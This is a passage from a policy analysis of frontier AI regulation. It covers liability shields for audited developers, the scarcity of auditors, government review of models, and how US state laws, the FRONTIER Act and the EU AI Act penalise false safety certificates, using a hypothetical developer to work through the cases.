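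In a voluntary scheme, a carefully chosen presumption could both attract developers and leave them with a reason to be careful. Assume a full audit costs $1 million, roughly the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an audit that examines what a developer actually did. If Dunmore can pay the whole loss and retests, it faces $10 million of expected compensation without a certificate and *q* × $10 million with one. It would buy the audit if *q* were below 90% and retest if *q* were above 50%, so the presumption would achieve both aims if *q* fell between those figures. But a legislature chooses only the wording of the presumption, and *q* depends on judges, juries and the evidence that plaintiffs obtain.

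### What the example leaves out

In the example, *q* is the same whether or not Dunmore retests. In a real case, the families would have a better chance of overcoming the presumption if Dunmore had skipped an obvious precaution. Suppose they would succeed 60% of the time if it had not retested, but only 20% of the time if it had. Retesting would then cut Dunmore's expected compensation from $12 million to $2 million, so it would be well worth $5 million. A presumption does the least damage when overcoming it depends on what the developer did, and the most when it depends on unrelated factors, such as whether the plaintiffs could afford an expert witness.

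Full liability in the example is also simpler than negligence law, under which Dunmore pays only if it was careless. If courts judged perfectly, they would find it careless not to retest, because a $5 million retest prevents $10 million of expected harm. They would then make Dunmore pay only for the half of disasters that retesting would have prevented, so skipping the retest would still cost it $10 million on average. But real courts make mistakes in both directions, and families may be unable to prove that a retest would have found the fault.

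Nobody knows the probabilities either. If Dunmore sincerely believes that the chance of disaster is 0.1%, even full liability gives it little reason to spend the money. A precise standard can help because it does not depend on the developer's own estimate of the danger.

Developers have reasons to take care besides lawsuits. Careless developers can lose customers and staff or face penalties from regulators, and most people who build these models do not want to hurt anyone. Medicine offers some evidence that such motives can keep care from getting worse when patients cannot sue. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, although their relatives could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared the two groups in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no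 measurable worsening in patients' outcomes. Much of the care that doctors cut therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

This is the best argument for legal certainty. Fear of lawsuits can lead to wasteful precautions, and it might lead a developer to keep a useful model from the public. But a developer that skips a retest will probably see no result for years, whereas a doctor meets the patient and soon sees many of the results of poor care. Even in the example, Dunmore would avoid disaster in 98% of years without retesting, so its managers could easily conclude that the test was unnecessary.

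The totals also don't show who bears the loss. With immunity, the $1 billion falls on the patients, their families and the hospitals, who had no part in choosing the standard or the auditor.

A regulator could solve this problem for retesting by adding it to the standard, since a developer would then have to retest to keep its certificate, even with immunity. But the same problem would arise with the next precaution the standard omits. In frontier AI, the developer will usually discover that precaution first, because it sees its new models before the regulator does. Under immunity, it would have no financial reason to act on what it had learned, and other developers might not hear of the precaution until the standard changed.

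Legislators could narrow a shield so that developers keep more of their incentive to take care. The shield could lapse when the developer substantially changes the model. It could protect a developer only for omitting precautions that the standard's drafters expressly considered and decided not to require. It could also exclude dangers that the developer knew about, although that might discourage developers from looking for them. But each condition gives the parties something new to dispute, which reduces the legal certainty that was the main reason for the shield.

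### Capture, scarce auditors and new competitors

Other critics worry about who would control the certificates. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, published a paper on outside assessment of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the paper warns about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new rivals. It also points out that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. If an auditor examined only catastrophic risk, a broad liability shield could protect the developer against claims over discrimination that nobody had checked for.

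Miranda Bogen, a co-author of the paper who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Liability is plausibly one of those tools. A developer is more likely to act on an unwelcome audit finding if ignoring it could cost $1 billion.

A shortage of auditors would make the competitive problem worse. At an event described in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Miles Brundage noted that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, has about 800 staff, which he thought was probably more than the entire field of AI assurance. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X argues that a shortage can limit who gets to compete, and imagines a market with three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment. A large developer can keep an auditor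 on retainer and survive a delay that might ruin a company of 12 engineers.

A shield would make that delay more expensive. In the example, a developer that met the standard would have expected liability of $20 million a year, which immunity would remove. An equally careful newcomer that waited nine months for an auditor would bear about $15 million that its certified rival would not. Investors or insurers might charge it more for that reason alone, even though its models were no more dangerous.

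The reply is partly that the rules would exempt most newcomers. The FRONTIER Act reserves its adequacy assessments for very large developers, and the newsletter gives the sponsors credit for this and for the yearly official review of the market for IVOs. It still thinks a review would come too late if only a few IVOs had formed by then. It proposes that Congress should:

- publish waiting times for assessments;
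- let new kinds of evaluator qualify by showing that their methods work;
- decide whether a developer may take valid evidence from one evaluator to another;
- require written reasons for consequential decisions;
- test the evaluators' own performance periodically.

Portable evidence would help a developer leave a slow or careless auditor without repeating a year's work. It might also help a developer leave a strict auditor, so the new auditor should see the previous auditor's findings as well as the evidence.

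In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups as they try to reach the frontier. She thinks the effect depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. Supporters of verification answer that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. The argument in Fortune is that the FRONTIER Act would draw engineers, security researchers and auditors into a new profession, much as company audits created the accounting profession. That could well happen over a decade, but it would be little help to a developer that needs a certificate in 2028. It also doesn't require a liability shield, since compulsory audits would create demand without one.

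### Should the government do the reviewing?

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, would rather the government examine models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside organisations can help developers test their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. On 10 November 2026 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before their first release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release, but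 could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Dunmore's retraining would probably count as a substantial modification, so the government would have had a chance to examine the model between June and September. Such a review is better timed than a yearly audit but narrower in scope. The review MeriTalk describes covers cyber capabilities and weapons, while the Illinois auditor also checks internal controls and whether public statements are true.

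The small number of developers also favours government review. Khan observes that governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, and that there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessment could be quicker to set up, and it avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their assessors. She accepts that the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, which would make a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

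The main replies concern speed and politics. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He adds that giving an agency power over releases would expose developers to political pressure, citing the order of 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. The order came after another company reported finding a way around the model's safeguards, and the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Private verifiers might be less exposed to pressure from the White House, though under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to restrict a model.

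Officials lack capacity too. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, at $15 million and says it needs at least $100 million a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no institution, public or private, has carried out frontier evaluation at scale. OpenAI's plan and Gottheimer's bill both let developers release a model if officials miss a deadline, so Khan's criticism of the plan applies equally to the bill. The busier officials are, the more likely they are to miss the deadline and leave developers free to release.

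If a government agency reviewed the models, Congress would still have to decide whether to shield developers and how much the agency's approval should count. Dunmore could show that approval to a jury just as it could show an auditor's certificate. Officials can miss a danger, and a developer can learn of one the day after they approve the model. Independent government reviewers would address the worry about auditors who depend on their clients, but a shield would still remove Dunmore's reason to retest.

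### What developers and advocates support

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for compulsory outside examinations. Neither has asked for immunity in return.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with safety requirements. It says the rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors". The most capable developers would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. Once it had the capacity, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models beforehand, but it could not block their release. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks.

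In September OpenAI went further on audits. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that the company supports the FRONTIER Act's independent adequacy assessments. But a spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill, so later reports that it "backs" the act overstate its position.

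The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbour, but OpenAI does not say whether it would accept a presumption in favour of audited developers or protection limited to certain claims. Khan calls the phrase "a stance rather than a standard" and says a workable law would have to specify the standard of care, who may sue, and whether compliance is a safe harbour or only evidence of due care.

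Anthropic (2026), a framework published the same month, is much more explicit. It would require developers to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, though it accepts that a mature field of evaluators does not yet exist. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of each risk. Government could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic says compliance with a federal regime should not itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also opposes overriding state law unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, so supporting private regulators does not commit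 anyone to supporting a liability shield.

ARI takes the same position on liability and applies it to every examination, whether officials or private verifiers carry it out. Its plan for introducing private verifiers has three phases:

1. The government examines every developer.
2. For each type of risk, the government and an accredited IVO that the developer has chosen both examine it.
3. Two IVOs examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

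A type of risk would move to the next phase only after officials certified that enough accredited verifiers existed. Officials would always carry out some examinations themselves. ARI would let a developer satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal rule that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. This would save the developer from doing the same work twice, but would not affect an injured person's claim. Under ARI's proposal, verifiers might have limited protection from lawsuits while officials examined the same risks, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers' work.

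| | Compulsory outside examination? | Legal protection for developers that pass? | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, yearly audits and periodic technical assessments | No "blanket" safe harbour. It has not ruled out a narrower one | Not for CAISI, in the June proposal |
| Anthropic | Yes, by at least one qualified evaluator | None from compliance itself | Several options, including an agency or a court |
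| ARI | Yes, by the government first | None | Government emergency orders, which lapse after 72 hours unless officials go to court |
| Fathom | Opt-in under its IVO model, but it welcomed the compulsory federal bill | It has proposed a rebuttable presumption | It wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent |

The companies' support for audits may still serve their interests, since they can afford audits more easily than a new rival can. But their support for audits doesn't mean they support a liability shield, nor does a vote for compulsory audits imply support for limiting lawsuits.

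Congress has not enacted the federal proposals for audits and reviews before release, according to Tam's *United States*, a legal briefing from late November 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while the other party holds the White House.

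## What counts as a false safety certificate in law

People who rely on a certificate need the statements behind it to be true, whether or not it shields Dunmore from liability. Suppose Dunmore's new model completed 18 of the 20 hacking tasks, above the threshold of 15 in Dunmore's framework, but managers released it without the extra safeguards they had promised. They could tell customers that the model had stayed below the threshold, leave the test off the list they give the auditor, or send the state a summary with the wrong score. The auditor could also discover the truth and sign a clean report anyway.

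None of the American frontier AI laws creates a separate offence of false certification, though legislators have created such offences for other products. A cigarette maker that knowingly makes a false certification under California's fire-safety law faces a penalty of up to $10,000 each time, according to the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Laws, Regulations and Annotations*. An attorney general who suspects a false AI certificate must rely on a more general ban, and these bans differ in whose statements they cover.

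| Rule | Whose statement, and to whom | State of mind required | Good-faith exception | Maximum penalty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer, to anyone | None stated | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act | Developer, to anyone | None stated | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
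| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) (bill) | Developer, in a model's transparency report | Knowledge | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating states |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(p) (bill) | Very large developer, in its post-assessment report to the Under Secretary | None stated | No | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating states |
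| FRONTIER Act, section 5(o) (bill) | IVO, in a report or opinion | Knowledge | No | No fine, but loss of licence | Under Secretary |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Company, to a national authority or notified body that asked for information | None stated | No | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Provider of a general-purpose model, to the Commission | Intention or negligence | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
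| FTC Act, section 5 | Company, to customers | None | No | Usually no fine for a first violation | Federal Trade Commission |
| Main federal securities fraud rule | Anyone, in connection with buying or selling securities | Intent, or in most courts recklessness | Not needed | Investors' losses, fines and prison | Regulators, prosecutors and investors |

### Statements to the public

A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can violate SB 53's ban, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, whoever the audience is. Dunmore could break the ban in an advertisement, an interview with its auditor or a letter to the state. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same wording.

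The attorney general does not have to prove that Dunmore knew its statement was false. Suppose a spokeswoman misreads a spreadsheet and announces that the model completed 8 hacking tasks when it completed 18. She is sincere, but the exception protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If she never checked the figure with the testers, a court could find the announcement unreasonable and penalise Dunmore. The test is therefore close to negligence, although the statutes do not specify which side must prove that the exception applies.

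The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a different test. According to the National Law Review, it banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. Legislators then replaced this with a ban similar to California's. PolicyRisk, an unofficial guide to state bills, says the new version bans materially false or misleading claims, and does not mention knowledge. The change makes careless statements easier to punish, but the ban no longer refers to omissions.

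Before California passed SB 53, amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

These bans carry no penalty for small developers. New York's ban applies to all frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), as do the bans in California and Illinois. But the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* covers only large developers, and New York and Illinois limit their penalties in the same way.

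The main false-statement clause in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is much narrower. Under section 4(e), a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or "convey a false impression", in the transparency report it publishes for a model. The clause does not cover the developer's framework, press interviews or incident reports. Its good-faith exception adds little, because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly be making it in good faith. But the federal penalty would apply to frontier developers of every size, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

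General laws fill some of these gaps. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, including omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. The FTC does not have to prove intent, but it can usually seek fines only when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. Customers cannot sue under the act.

Californian consumer law sets smaller penalties but lets more officials enforce it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, the attorney general and many local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's advertising rules. But if Dunmore knowingly used a false certificate to obtain payment under a state contract, it could owe three times the state's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, according to a table from the California Attorney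 General.

Under securities law, investors can sue for their own losses if Dunmore deceived them about something important, either intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly. This applies even if they bought shares in a private company. The patients in the September disaster could not use this rule because they did not buy or sell Dunmore's shares.

### Statements to auditors and regulators

A lie to an auditor can violate the state bans, because those bans cover statements to anyone. If Dunmore's safety manager falsely told the auditor that the model had completed 8 tasks, the attorney general could treat that as a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if the public never heard it.

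The EU act goes further in one respect, by expressly penalising incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to notified bodies. But general-purpose models do not need a notified body, so this rule would not protect an outside evaluator that Dunmore hired to test its main model. Article 101 would apply if Dunmore misled the Commission instead. With worldwide turnover of €20 billion, Dunmore could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission would have to show that Dunmore acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that made an honest mistake should not be fined.

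The U.S. House bill's strictest rule for very large developers covers the report they send to the Under Secretary after an IVO's assessment. Section 5(p) penalises any "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report. It does not require the developer to have known of the error and has no good-faith exception, so an innocent but material error could bring a penalty.

The strict rule is narrow, however. Before sending that report, the developer must describe its corrective actions to the IVO, and section 5(p) does not expressly penalise a lie in this description. It also does not mention lies in the developer's response to a supplemental report, which an IVO issues when the risk changes between regular assessments. If Dunmore falsely told the Under Secretary in that response that it had fixed a problem, prosecutors could still charge it with the general federal crime of lying to the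 government, but they would have to prove that Dunmore knew the statement was false and acted wilfully.

Lawmakers wrote separate penalties for mistakes in a developer's registration details, such as the names of its owners. The Illinois emergency management agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct false information in this filing. The federal bill would allow $10,000 a day. Neither rule requires the developer to have known about the error.

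### Statements by auditors

An IVO that knowingly made a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion would break section 5(o) of the federal bill. The breach carries no fine, but the IVO could lose its licence, because regulations under the bill must require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that it has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

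The lead assessor must also certify that the report is accurate and "does not omit any material information". If the IVO carelessly left out Dunmore's test result, it would not have broken section 5(o), because it did not know about the omission. But the certification would be wrong, and the Under Secretary could argue that the IVO had not met its reporting duties. It is unclear whether an honest mistake of this kind would require revocation.

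The auditors who conduct the bill's annual compliance audits face even fewer sanctions. They are not IVOs, so section 5(o) does not apply to them and they have no licence that could be revoked. A lead auditor must sign to certify the results, but the bill sets no penalty for certifying them falsely. The Illinois act has the same gap, since its penalties apply only to developers. S10373, the New York State Senate bill on third-party verifiers, would also direct its penalties at developers, though the state could write rules for revoking a verifier's accreditation.

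An auditor who lies can still be liable under other laws. A client or investor who relied on the report might sue for fraud, and prosecutors might charge the auditor under general fraud statutes. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue commercial certifiers, as it did with the privacy seal company TRUSTe. It has limited power over nonprofits, which include several of the leading AI evaluators. The EU allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for notified bodies that break their duties under the AI Act.

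### A true certificate advertised beyond its scope

Suppose Dunmore holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its office assistant and puts the certification badge on the page advertising its frontier model, beside the words "independently certified AI". Each word may be accurate, but many customers would assume the certificate covers that model.

The state bans cover misleading statements as well as false ones, so literal truth would not be a defence for Dunmore. The attorney general would have more difficulty with the statement's subject, because Dunmore could reply that its badge concerned ordinary quality management, not catastrophic risk or its framework. That reply would fail if the page claimed that the certificate proved Dunmore could keep dangerous capabilities under control.

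Consumer law fits this case better because it doesn't require a link to catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive specifically bans telling consumers that an outside body has approved a product when it hasn't, or when the company breaks the terms of the approval. International rules also require certifiers to stop clients from implying that a certificate covers activities outside its scope. The certifier could therefore suspend or withdraw Dunmore's certificate without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

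The federal bill's phrase "convey a false impression" describes this badge well, but section 4(e) would apply only if Dunmore put the claim in its transparency report, the claim was about a subject the report must cover, and Dunmore knew it was misleading.

### A certificate left online after the model changes

Dunmore's March certificate was accurate when posted, but the company retrained the model in June. The state laws forbid developers to "make" a false or misleading statement, but do not expressly require them to correct a true statement that has become out of date. Dunmore would argue that it made a single true statement in March. The attorney general would argue that, by keeping up a page that reads "our model has passed an independent safety audit", Dunmore makes the claim anew to everyone who visits it.

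The wording of the page could decide the case. The sentence "An auditor found that we substantially complied with our framework last year" remains true after the retraining, but a claim about "our current model" does not. Dunmore would struggle to call that claim reasonable once its staff knew about the change.

The attorney general would have a stronger case if Dunmore repeated the claim. All three states require a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model. If Dunmore cited the March audit in June without mentioning that it came before the retraining, it would be making a new statement while knowing the model had changed. The federal bill also requires a report after a substantial modification, but its definition concerns changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature. Longer unsupervised work might count as a new feature, but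 retraining alone might not.

Even if the old page broke the law, SB 53 does not specify whether 100 days online would be one violation or 100. In California's law on labelling AI-generated content, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* makes each day a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000. A court could infer that legislators would have used the same words in SB 53 if they had wanted daily penalties.

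The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to renew its registration statement whenever the information in it materially changes. A similar duty for published audit results would settle the case of a result that has become outdated. A developer could meet it by adding a sentence with the date of the audit and any major changes since then.

### An audit summary that omits the main finding

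Suppose the auditor reports that Dunmore released its model without the promised safeguards. Dunmore's summary reads, "The auditor reviewed our controls and recommended improvements to our documentation." The auditor did both, but the summary omits the most important finding.

Illinois law covers this well. The summary is a misleading statement about Dunmore's compliance with its framework, and Dunmore could hardly claim good faith after reading the report. The attorney general could also seek a penalty on the separate ground that Dunmore had failed to publish the "high-level summary of the audit findings" that the act requires.

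Section 4(e) of the federal bill does not cover the audit summary, which section 4(c) requires. It covers only statements in the transparency report that section 4(d) requires for each model. Section 4(e) would not apply even to a deliberate lie in the summary, unless Dunmore repeated the lie in the transparency report and it concerned a subject that report has to cover.

The US Attorney General could also argue that a document without the main finding may not count as the summary "of the audit findings" that section 4(c) requires. Section 4(j) penalises every violation of section 4 by up to $1 million a day, and the government does not have to prove knowledge. Dunmore would reply that the term "high-level" lets it choose what to include. It could add that Congress expressly banned false statements in one kind of document but not in this kind. The government's argument seems reasonable, but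 a court could reject it.

Readers could catch some omissions, because Dunmore would have to publish a redacted copy of the report too. But Dunmore might redact the same finding, claiming that publishing it would compromise its security. For IVO reports, the US Attorney General or a participating state could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The bill has no such procedure for compliance audits, although the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy.

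The bill could also weaken the state law that covers this case, because a developer could argue that the bill's override of state transparency rules includes the Illinois ban on misleading statements. General consumer protection law would still apply, but with lower penalties. Congress could close the gap by extending section 4(e) to everything a developer publishes under section 4. Under New York's S10373, the verifier would write the summary, so Dunmore would have less opportunity to distort it.

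### Information withheld from an honest auditor

In this case, Dunmore leaves the failed test out of its records, and the auditor signs a clean report without knowing about the test. The auditor's conclusion is false, but the auditor has not lied. Section 5(o) requires knowledge, so it would not apply to an IVO in this position.

Dunmore's own liability depends partly on what its managers said. If the auditor asked whether the list of tests was complete and a manager said yes, that was a false statement. If nobody asked and nobody claimed it was complete, the attorney general would have to argue that the list itself was misleading. Courts are often reluctant to treat complete silence as a statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main part of the federal securities fraud rule, investors could not sue over a pure omission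 but could sue over a half-truth, where leaving out a fact makes a company's other statements misleading.

Access rules are more useful here because a developer can break them by withholding a document, even without making a false statement. Illinois gives the auditor a right to all reasonably necessary materials, but its penalty clause does not mention a denial of access. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the missing records was not the audit the act required. The federal bill would penalise a developer directly for denying access. Under the bill, compliance auditors would have a right to everything reasonably necessary, but an IVO would be entitled only to timely access "upon request". Dunmore might therefore escape a penalty for withholding a document the IVO did not know to ask for.

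Dunmore would probably commit a clearer violation later, when it published the result. If it announced that an independent audit had confirmed its compliance while managers knew about the hidden test, the announcement would be misleading even though it accurately reported the auditor's opinion.

Financial regulation offers a more direct solution. US securities rules forbid directors and officers of listed companies to mislead the accountants who audit their financial statements, whether by false statements or by omissions. Legislators could adopt the same rule for AI audits. Even without such a rule, the letter that managers normally sign for their auditor could state that it lists every relevant test, so that hiding a test would make that statement false.

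### A sincere risk estimate that proves wrong

Suppose Dunmore publishes an estimate that its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the hospital disaster happens nine months later. The disaster does not prove that the estimate was false, because an event with a probability of 0.1% still happens occasionally.

The state exception depends on whether the estimate was sincere and reasonable when Dunmore made it. It should protect Dunmore if experienced staff reached the figure after thorough testing. But if the chief executive chose 0.1% without consulting anyone, the statement could break the law even if he believed it. If he published the figure after his safety team had given him an estimate of 3%, he would also find it hard to show good faith.

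The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction for investors in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). A sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how they reached it. An investor reading "we estimate the risk at 0.1%" might reasonably assume that Dunmore had tested the model and that its own experts did not strongly disagree.

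Section 4(e) gives developers more protection because it requires knowledge. The chief executive who guessed sincerely would not have broken it, but the one who ignored his safety team might have, if prosecutors could prove that he did not believe his own figure.

A comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that these bans give companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all, because what they say could lead to an accusation. The good-faith exception reduces the legal risk but does not remove it, because a company may still have to defend its reasoning in court after a disaster. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they could make the summaries vague. Dunmore could protect itself better by publishing a range with the estimate, describing the tests behind it and disclosing any serious disagreement among its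 staff.

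## Whether penalties deter false safety statements

Suppose Dunmore's managers are deciding whether to admit that their new model completed 18 of the 20 hacking tasks. If they admit it, they have to add the promised safeguards and delay the release by several weeks. If they claim that the model stayed below their threshold of 15, they break the state bans on false statements. The bans will deter them if they expect to lose more by lying than they gain.

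### What a $1 million fine can deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cared only about money would make a false statement when

*G* > *p* × (*F* + *R*).

Here *G* is the company's gain from the statement and *p* is the probability that someone detects and proves the falsehood. *F* is the fine, and *R* is the company's other losses if that happens, such as paying damages and losing customers and staff.

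Suppose Dunmore gains $10 million from a false safety statement. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, Dunmore would keep $9 million, and the fine alone would not deter it. Its other losses from being caught would have to exceed $9 million, and they would have to be larger still if detection were uncertain. A court order to hand over the gain would reduce the other losses needed.

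| Chance of detection | Other losses needed to deter the lie | Other losses needed if Dunmore must also hand over the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 million | None |
| 50% | $19 million | $9 million |
| One in three | $29 million | $19 million |
| 10% | $99 million | $89 million |

The cap is tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, which is unaudited, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the states' threshold for a large developer, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

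A false statement on a website could break the law in California, New York and Illinois at once, but the three maximum fines for a first violation total only $3 million. Few executives explicitly weigh the fines against the benefits of lying, and many would refuse to lie regardless. For those who are tempted, the fines matter much less than the other losses they would risk.

### If every day counts as a violation

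Daily penalties change the result considerably. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill with penalties of up to $1 million a day, Dunmore could owe $100 million if it left its false claim in place for 100 days. With a fine that large, the lie would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below 10%. If the chance of detection were one in three, the expected fine at the maximum daily rate would match the $10 million gain after 30 days.

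This assumes that Dunmore gains a fixed amount. If the lie keeps on sale a model that earns an extra $2 million a day, a fine of $1 million a day will always total less than the gain, even if detection is certain. For a company taking in $178 million a day, a lie that raised revenue by more than 0.6% would bring in more than the maximum daily fine.

Days count toward the penalty only while a violation continues, and Dunmore could argue, as with its outdated certificate, that it made the statement only once. The government could answer that the bill requires the report to include the results of each risk assessment, and that a report with the wrong score lacks those results until someone corrects it. Dunmore would reply that Congress wrote a separate rule for false statements in these reports, and that this rule applies only if the company knew the statement was false. Congress could settle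 the matter by adding a sentence to the bill saying that a false statement remains a continuing violation until its author corrects or withdraws it.

If a court also counted each day as a separate violation under the state laws, the maximum penalty for a false statement left online for 100 days would be $100 million in California instead of $1 million. In New York or Illinois, where the first violation carries up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each, the maximum would be $298 million.

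Californian courts have sometimes turned the small penalties in consumer law into very large ones by counting many violations. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state's highest court counted violations by the number of people who received the misrepresentation. In 2020 a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeal court reduced this to $302 million in 2022. A prosecutor may get more from consumer law than from SB 53, the new AI law. A court would probably hesitate to count SB 53 violations the same way, because 10,000 readers at $1 million each would mean a fine of $10 billion.

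### What companies lose besides the fine

When companies lie to investors, the loss of reputation is usually much larger than the legal penalty. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies against which US regulators took action for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. To estimate the reputational loss, the researchers measured how far each company's market value fell when news of the misconduct came out. They then subtracted the legal penalties and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the market value. The remainder was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

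For each dollar by which it had inflated its value, the average company lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. If the inflation is treated as the company's gain, lying loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 25%. The reputation figure is the loss left after subtracting the other two amounts, so it may include the effect of other bad news that investors learned at the same time. The sample also includes only companies that regulators caught.

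Dunmore might lose much less. A company's reputation suffers mainly when the people it has cheated stop dealing with it or demand better terms. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, studied British companies that financial regulators had penalised. It found reputational losses nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but no such losses when it hurt third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, reached a similar result for pollution, finding that companies' value fell by about as much as their legal penalties.

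A lie about catastrophic risk mainly endangers third parties. A software company that uses Dunmore's model to write code loses nothing directly if the model could also disable a hospital, so it might keep its subscription. Some of Dunmore's other partners would have more reason to act. Safety researchers might resign, a government might cancel a contract, and investors might sue if the lie had persuaded them to buy shares. Because fines are capped, whether a frontier developer is deterred from lying depends on how much it would lose in these other ways, and that amount is unknown.

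### How often anyone finds out

Most corporate fraud seems to escape detection. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators and journalists examined them unusually closely. The paper compares the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at similar companies. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is even lower. The paper also estimates that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

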